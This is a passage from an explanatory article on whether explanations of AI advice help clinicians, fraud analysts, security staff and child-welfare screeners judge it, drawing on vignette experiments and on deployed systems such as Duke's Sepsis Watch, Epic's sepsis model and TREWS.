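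A count like this gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one, and it mixes studies in which the advice was nearly always right with studies in which it was often wrong. Most of the experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of real or invented patients, because researchers cannot ethically give doctors bad advice about people in their care. Participants therefore work without the interruptions of a real shift, and their mistakes harm no one.

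### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment, led by the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour, that deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working well enough. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

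According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, the clinicians first assessed two vignettes without AI, to establish their normal accuracy. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

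The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes how the researchers biased the model. Each clinician was shown one of three versions. One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. In every version, the predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

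These faults were artificial but plausible. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) had shown that networks can recognise a patient's age, body mass index and small differences in image processing from a chest X-ray. Any of these could become a shortcut like those in the COVID-19 models.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
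|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, but this was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have undone more than half of the loss or added slightly to it. When predictions came without explanations, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, the same kind of error the biased models made.

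These averages give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel the model's benefit. Unexplained predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points when they were sound and lowered it by 11.3 when they were biased, so they would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of them were biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. Both figures are imprecise and assume that an unnecessary diagnosis does as much harm as a missed one.

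The heat maps contained evidence of the fault. For the age bias, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density indicates a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told MDedge that the team considered such maps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

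To use the map, however, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted the bones and conclude that the prediction was worthless, not just that the map was imprecise. Heat maps can point to the wrong place even when a network is right, as Saporta and colleagues found with pacemakers and tubes. Nothing on the screen mentioned age, and clinicians had little chance to spot the pattern from three biased vignettes among patients with many other problems. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers suggested that training or written descriptions might work better.

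The participants were also relatively young, with a median age of 34, and their work was making treatment decisions rather than reading images. Other specialists might have understood the maps better.

### Arrows and boxes on X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each physician received eight cases with a written finding and a suggested diagnosis. For half of the cases, chosen at random, arrows pointed to the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, but a radiologist had prepared all of it and drawn the arrows.

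The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by about 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, but they had little room to improve. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for radiologists who saw no arrows and believed the advice came from a colleague.

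All the advice was correct, so physicians who agreed with it got the answer right. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or only made them more likely to agree. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case. They had used the same X-rays in an earlier study that included wrong advice, which physicians often failed to reject.

The arrows hardly affected physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. The supposed source of the advice affected radiologists' confidence more. They were 0.32 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, when they thought an AI rather than another radiologist had agreed with them.

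A further experiment, published in 2024, added wrong advice. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, looked at eight chest X-rays and then received simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw what the researchers classed as a global explanation, the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two images similar.

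| Share of correct diagnoses | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did significantly better with the box when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they did slightly worse with it. That difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, too few to rule out a real effect. With either explanation, physicians misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

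Across the eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice, physicians who saw the box were correct about 75.5% of the time. The simulated system was correct 75% of the time, so accepting all its advice without looking at the X-rays would have worked about as well. Physicians spent less time on the advice when they saw a box, and they aligned with it faster whether it was right or wrong. But they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful than physicians who saw a typical example.

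The effect varied with expertise in a way that is hard to interpret. When the advice was right, the box helped radiologists only if the system's reported confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. This complicated pattern comes from a single experiment and needs to be replicated.

Nobody in this experiment received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either explanation was better than none. In the neurosurgery study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, which did include that comparison, saliency maps raised the surgeons' accuracy by only 0.8 points over predictions alone.

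### Choosing an antidepressant

Experts often disagree about treatment, and it may take weeks to learn whether a drug has worked. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, studied such decisions with 220 US clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for five invented patients, who each appeared repeatedly under different names and ages.

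Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and twelve with simulated recommendations, eight of them correct and four wrong. The screen also listed four other options, which were reasonable even when the main recommendation was wrong. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of the system's accuracy.

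The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone. Correct recommendations raised the clinicians' score to 0.384, but the change was not significant. Wrong recommendations lowered it significantly, to 0.299.

Jacobs and colleagues compared four ways of presenting a recommendation. One had no explanation, and another had a placebo sentence stating only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history, and a heuristic-based one gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

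| Average score | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong recommendations came with facts from the history. That score was significantly below their score without AI, but not significantly below their score for wrong recommendations with no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations failed to protect prescribers from wrong recommendations, and weaker evidence that a list of facts lowered their scores further.

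Reliance varied surprisingly widely with knowledge of machine learning. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful, so clinicians' opinions of the advice were a poor guide to whether they followed it. Those with greater familiarity were also more confident and less accurate.

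The low scores also raise doubts about the scoring standard. These clinicians typically had ten years' experience of prescribing antidepressants but earned little more than a third of the available points. They may have chosen badly, or competent prescribers may disagree with five academics from the northeastern United States. Recruiting through social media over two days, with a $20 gift card for taking part, may also have attracted some people who did not try very hard.

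### Experts and novices with the same advice

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared experts and novices more directly by giving 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people AI advice about images of skin disease. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, some participants saw only a prediction and the system's confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation from a large language model.

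*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the written explanations made lay people more dependent on the system. When the system was right, the explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than predictions alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

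Physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with the explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that the persuasive effect weakened sharply with clinical training but did not disappear.

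This is the best evidence in these experiments that expertise protects people from a persuasive but wrong explanation. It is compatible with Jabbour's results, in which a biased model lowered trained clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, because the model's predictions caused that drop and the heat maps failed to reverse it. In the skin study, plausible text added little to the harm among physicians. A doctor can also check the skin for a feature that the text describes, but it is harder to work out how a bright collarbone on a heat map relates to pneumonia.

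In another vignette experiment, a language model's step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and by 7.2% compared with the model's answer alone. It also raised accuracy more than a list of possible diagnoses did. These figures are averages over all the cases, so they do not show how accurate physicians were when the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

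Professional training protected radiographers less. They take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each person judged whether three sets of X-rays, mostly of arms and hands, showed any disease or injury. They first answered alone, then saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and later the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with its percentage confidence.

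The AI had done well on images similar to its training data but was right on only 12 of the 21 sets of hospital images used in the study (57%). Its feedback improved participants' accuracy, except when the feedback was wrong or when students were looking at images that showed disease or injury. Both groups trusted the AI less by the end, which was sensible given its error rate.

Explanations have shown some benefit for dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reported that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), also found that they diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to experience, with a correlation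 of −0.08 among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis. Differences in expertise within a profession may therefore matter less than the difference between professionals and the public.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* found a similar pattern among 10 lung-cancer specialists and 10 other doctors, who predicted how real patients' disease would develop. When they saw the tool's predictions and SHAP explanations, their accuracy in judging whether the disease would come under control rose from 57% to 65%. The share of true cases they identified rose by 15 points among specialists and 13 among the others. But the doctors saw the predictions and explanations together, so either could have caused the improvement.

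### Fraud alerts and drone intrusions

Outside medicine, few experiments have involved people who do the job. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports one in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions, using a model already in use. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and then with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. They were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered part of the loss.

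Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied the question again in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They removed several simplifications that had made the first experiment unlike the analysts' normal work. This time they found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on the score alone. Even with real analysts and real transactions, the apparent benefit of an explanation can evidently depend on details of the test.

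Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Their paper calls the 57 participants operators, but they needed experience only with AI or machine learning, not with security or drones. They are better described as technically knowledgeable novices, and their results cannot establish how security staff would behave.

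Each participant checked 20 alerts. The detection system was right on 14 of them and wrong on six. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another could use a dashboard that showed SHAP values, counterfactual explanations and charts of how each feature affected the predictions, and that let users change an input and see the new prediction. The last group could get the same information by asking a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers chose alerts for which the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so participants had to look at other evidence.

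| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first judgement when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy far more than the pooled experiments with the public would suggest. People abandoned more of their own correct judgements, but accuracy still rose because the system was right more often than it was wrong. On yes-or-no decisions, a 12-point rise in agreement regardless of whether the system was right would add about 5 points to accuracy. The dashboard added 12 points, so it probably also helped people recognise some of the correct alerts.

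The chatbot seems to have led to the most overreliance. Participants rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) but made slightly fewer correct decisions with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people more readily accept advice without checking the data when it comes as a fluent answer. However, their statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they do not show that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. With 19 people in each group, a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

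### Whether the operator could check the reason

In the maze experiments with the public, explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check. A person can follow a suggested path and see whether it reaches the exit. Clinical explanations seldom make checking that easy. An arrow can show a physician a cloudy patch on an X-ray, but the physician still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia.

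*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of medical images and found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. Explanations that contained a lot of incorrect information also reduced performance when the advice was right. Explanations helped when they were correct for right advice and incorrect for wrong advice, because users could then judge the advice by checking the explanation.

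Jabbour's biased model nearly met this condition, because its heat maps looked wrong when its predictions were wrong. The clinicians still did not benefit, which suggests that people also need to know what a visible fault means. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, a prescriber could confirm every fact from the patient's history without learning whether those facts justified the drug. A prescriber shown a rule could at least read how the facts were connected to the recommendation. After wrong recommendations, scores were higher with rules (0.327) than with facts (0.262), but the difference was not statistically significant.

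Changing the form of the advice may work better than explaining it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending a response, participants' decisions remained unbiased.

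## What happened where systems were in daily use

Staff who use a warning system every day watch it succeed and fail for months, hear what colleagues think of it, and read its output while other patients or callers wait. Studies of working systems can record all of this, whereas an experiment ends after each participant has judged a few dozen cases. But these studies provide weaker evidence about causes, because hospitals and agencies almost never randomly assign who sees an explanation. The most detailed records concern sepsis, where hospitals tried very different ways of getting a score to the person who could act on it.

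### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried a system that warned staff when patients were getting worse, but it led to alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many false or redundant alerts that they start to dismiss them unread, including the true ones. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a lower figure, reporting that nurses dismissed 63.4%.

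Duke launched its replacement, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. A nurse from the rapid response team, which deals with urgent cases throughout the hospital, watched a tablet that showed a coloured card for every emergency patient. Black meant that the patient already met Duke's criteria for sepsis, red meant that the model put the risk of sepsis above 60%, and orange and yellow meant medium and low risk. The physician in charge got a phone call from the nurse, not a pop-up, about every black or red card, and decided whether to treat.

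The tablet also tracked treatment, because doctors at Duke thought most failures came from missed follow-up steps rather than missed diagnoses. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that between March and August 2018, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Duke's system therefore included a checklist and a nurse to follow it up, which might have improved treatment with almost any model.

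The model was a neural network that updated each patient's risk every hour. It produced scores without explanations, and its builders made no deliberate effort to add any. They argued that sepsis has many causes but the recommended treatment is much the same for all of them, so a physician would gain little from knowing the reasons for a score. Specialists also disagree about which patients have sepsis, so there is no agreed account of the disease to check an explanation against. Clinical leaders cared most about precision and were willing to give up interpretability to get it.

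Sendak and colleagues add that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. But regulators check those tests, and doctors learn their error rates, so Duke tried to supply something equivalent for the model.

The team tested the model on the hospital's own patients, and it had an AUC of 0.88 on past hospital admissions and 0.94 on later emergency visits. The team then ran the system for three months without letting it affect care, while senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. Staff also got a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a medicine label. It included a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further testing, and a note that the model gave no rationale for high scores.

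The team chose a threshold that one nurse could handle, allowing at most about four high-risk alerts an hour. An average day brought about seven high-risk patients, shown on red cards, and 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis. Precision at the red threshold was 20%, so one or two of the seven red cards would be correct. The false alerts burdened staff differently than pop-ups would have, because one nurse read every alert and called the physicians once about each patient.

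### How the nurses filled the gap

An anthropologist with separate funding studied Sepsis Watch through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The nurses had started reading through the patient's full record before phoning a physician, a step nobody had designed, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs do not need to be explainable but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work.

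The physicians therefore got their reasons from the nurse. Those reasons explained why the patient might have sepsis, not why the model had given a high score, and the two could differ. A nurse who knows that a card is red and looks for signs of infection will often find some, so a well-prepared phone call could make a score more convincing even if it was high for a bad reason.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe problems with the same system in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Starting in January 2019, they interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why the system had classified a patient as high-risk when the patient did not look septic, and the nurses could not answer. Some physicians wanted to know how and why the model made its predictions, and both groups felt they knew too little to judge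 whether it was valid. The interviews suggest that the lack of explanations caused problems, even though staff kept using the system.

The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. They thought it was better than the earlier software and had seen patients with red cards turn out to be septic. The physicians remembered patients who had gone to intensive care without a call, and calls about patients who turned out to have a flare-up of lung disease. The nurses may also have trusted the model more because three of the eight had helped develop the system, compared with one of the seven physicians, and because the project team had sent them figures on its success. The physicians may have trusted it less because every call interrupted them, often about a patient they were already treating.

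Some physicians who distrusted a warning still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. One described being more alert to sepsis because they were waiting for the phone to ring. Physicians could usefully rely on a warning without trusting it, since they could respond by checking the patient again. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how often physicians agreed with the nurse would have captured this effect.

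Relying on nurses to pass on the model's alerts by phone also delayed some warnings, and the model's accuracy figures do not include this delay. Nurses were uneasy about calling with little information, so they sometimes waited until more results in the record made the alert easier to defend. They also grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a change of shift. These habits made the calls more welcome but used up some of the hours gained by detecting sepsis early. An explanation might have shortened the wait, but nobody tested this.

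Duke changed the procedure in response to the interviews. Nurses no longer had to call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment, and Duke made the graph of each patient's risk over time less prominent on the screen. Physicians had also asked for feedback on sepsis cases that they had missed and the model had detected. Unlike an explanation of a single score, this feedback would have shown them when to believe the system.

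Neither of the builders' papers reports whether patients did better. The second gives only figures from before the launch, including a hospital death rate of 8.9% among patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, and a plan to compare treatment and deaths before and after. The hospital estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. The studies show that a hospital can get staff to use a model that gives no explanations, but not whether this saved lives or whether a hospital that put in far less work could do the same.

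### The Epic model and doctors' own suspicions

One emergency physician at Duke thought that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, because every time the physician ordered one, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. This was plausible, since the model's inputs included tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. They were included because they had made the model more accurate on past records. The physician had no list of the main inputs behind each score, which could have confirmed or refuted the suspicion at once.

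Epic's sepsis model, which runs in hundreds of US hospitals, had a similar weakness, and researchers measured its effect. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's AUC three times from scores it had produced in normal operation, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

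| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Suppose a patient arrives with a fever at eight o'clock. At ten a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and fifteen minutes later the patient's score jumps. In a test that uses the whole stay, this counts as a success for the model, but the alert is of little use to the doctor, who has just acted on the same suspicion. Before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the model ranked patients barely better than chance.

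The way Epic developed the model helps explain this. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who worked on an earlier Michigan study, points out that this amounts to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. A model with that target learns little about the patients clinicians miss, for whom a warning would be most useful.

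That earlier study, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or about 22 a day. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a precision of 12%, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

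The model could add less than those 843 correct alerts suggest, because most of the patients received antibiotics on time. It flagged a patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late in only 183 stays, or one in every 38 flagged. A hospital might still think this worthwhile, since late treatment can be fatal, but its staff would have to check many patients to find the few whose treatment an alert could change.

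Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset, not to a miscalculation by Epic, and argued that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that read only the headline AUC would not have known about the disagreement.

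Published weights for the first version would have let a hospital see whether ordering a test raised the score, but the Michigan team found the problem without them. It needed only the scores and the times of the doctors' orders to measure how well the model did before those orders. An explanation could have pointed to the problem, but it could not have shown that the AUC fell to 0.53. This is a strong argument for testing a system at the moment when its users need it.

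*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A nurse at one of those hospitals could not have known this from an alert.

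Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by an international consensus, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Both changes address criticisms of the first version. But the inputs still include medicines given and procedures carried out, so a hospital should check how well the new version predicts sepsis before treatment starts, as well as over the whole stay. Wong and colleagues also advise hospitals to silence some of the alerts.

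There is much less evidence about how staff responded to Epic's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) states that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023, but it cites a comparison of early-warning scores in general, so the figure may not describe the sepsis model. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues, 2022), a clinician at the University of Pennsylvania described often dismissing a sepsis pop-up just to clear the screen.

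### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, did show reasons for its alerts. Its page listed the measurements the model had used, with their values, and starred the most important ones. The software chose these by a simple form of feature attribution, replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and recording how much the predicted risk changed. The clinician then had to confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more results came in.

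For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model. Some believed it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it actually combined many measurements using patterns learned from past patients. The clinicians didn't think this mattered much, and didn't expect that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision.

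Clinicians had other grounds for trusting the system. They had seen how it behaved with different types of patient, colleagues or heads of department had recommended it, and they could question the developers and have the sensitivity of the alerts adjusted. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own. A star beside the lactate result does not answer these questions, which are about the model as a whole.

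The stars may still have been useful. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians had little time to explore such features, which may be the only reason they did not miss them. People can also be poor judges of what affects their decisions, as the experiment on antidepressants suggested. And everyone interviewed could see the list of measurements, so their answers cannot show how they would have managed with only a score.

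The timing of the alerts may have done more than the stars to make them understandable. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for some sign of organ failure before sending an alert. This gave up some of the early warning, but a doctor who went to the bedside could then check the alert and find something wrong. The nurses at Duke, by contrast, had to persuade physicians to worry about patients who still looked stable. When asked what would make them act before symptoms appeared, the Hopkins clinicians mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

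Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS monitored 469,419 patient visits and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that with most comparable systems, staff respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital has to hire people specifically to handle them.

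Clinicians confirmed sepsis in roughly 10,700 (38%) of the alerts they evaluated. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12% precision of Epic's first version at Michigan, where researchers applied a fixed definition of sepsis to the records afterwards. Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals had already seen the alerts when they confirmed them, which may have influenced some of their diagnoses. A system that waits for signs of organ failure before alerting would also have higher precision, whatever the quality of its model. A high rate of evaluation shows that staff responded to the alerts, but not how carefully they read the page.

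In a separate study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for differences between the patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that summarises the study, gives the relative reduction as 18.7%, which implies a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%. If the quick response caused the whole difference, there was one fewer death for every 30 patients.

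According to the review, quick responses may not have caused the better outcomes, because nobody chose at random which alerts got one. Clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when the patient has typical symptoms, and those patients may be easier to treat. A well-staffed ward may both answer alerts sooner and give better care overall. But doctors may also hurry to the sickest patients, which would make a quick response look less useful than it was. Adjustment accounts only for differences that appear in the records. The study also compared quick responses with slow or absent ones at hospitals that all had TREWS. It didn't compare TREWS with no system, or starred measurements with a plain list.

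The interviews are limited evidence because they took place at one hospital, with staff who volunteered and already used the system a great deal, and one of the researchers had a connection with Bayesian Health, the company behind it. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would let the tool decide for them and stop assessing patients, and one claimed to have seen this happen.

### Wrong scores in child protection

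In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches the county's records on everyone involved in a report and produces a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Screeners saw the score without the reasons for it. An investigation was the default for the highest scores, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

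For a period, a technical fault made the live system calculate some of its inputs incorrectly, so some families got the wrong score. This created an unplanned test of how far screeners relied on the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even in cases where they had to ask a supervisor before departing from its recommendation.

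The screeners managed this without any explanation of the scores. They had independent evidence, including the caller's account of what had happened, which the tool did not use. The clinicians who saw biased predictions of pneumonia also had other evidence, but they followed the predictions and made many wrong diagnoses. The two groups may have differed because the county's errors came from faulty data, so a score could contradict a family history that the screener had just read. A bias the model learned from past cases might not produce such a contradiction, because the screener may share that bias. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although that score could itself be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

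Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed workers who used the tool. The workers knew little about how it reached its scores and tried to guess its logic from cases they had seen. How far they relied on it depended on these guesses, on what they knew about a family that the county's records did not contain, and on pressure from the organisation. The mismatch between the tool's purpose and theirs also affected their reliance, since it predicted an event up to two years away while they were thinking about whether the child was safe now.

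Feature attribution would not remove that mismatch. A screener could learn that earlier reports had added three points to a score and still think a high score meant immediate danger. A plain statement of what the tool predicts and what information it leaves out would be more useful, and the county could use the same statement for every case.

### Security alarms

Analysts who watch computer networks have a similar problem. Many detection tools learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue in *Outside the Closed World* that this leaves a gap between what the tool reports and what the analyst needs to know, because unusual activity is often harmless. A large file transfer at three in the morning could be a theft or a new backup routine. An explanation that correctly cited the transfer's size and time would tell the analyst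 why the alarm went off, but not whether the transfer was a theft.

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed security staff about false alarms and found that many of the excess alarms are what the staff call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was looking for but that behaviour is legitimate in the organisation. To judge such an alarm, an analyst has to know, for example, that the finance department runs a certain program at the end of each month. Detecting the same behaviour more accurately would not reduce the number of these alarms.

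Benign triggers differ from false sepsis alerts, where the patient does not have the condition the model predicts. A hospital can reduce false sepsis alerts with a better model or a higher threshold. To reduce benign triggers, somebody has to give the tool information about the organisation or give the analyst a quick way to look it up. An explanation helps if it leads the analyst to the right person or record, but one that only describes the traffic pattern in more detail gives the analyst more to read.

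Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, gave working analysts explanations and recorded how they used them. The analysts rarely used them, and their decisions did not become more accurate. Because this was a pilot study and the analysts seldom opened the explanations, it shows little about what would happen if they did read them. It does show that making explanations available is not enough, which fits the experience of the Hopkins clinicians who had no time for theirs.

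### What observation cannot separate

Duke and Johns Hopkins each persuaded staff to use a model after an earlier alert system had annoyed them. Only one of the two models showed reasons for its output, but the cases also differed in many other ways.

| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for each alert | None | List of measurements, the most important starred |
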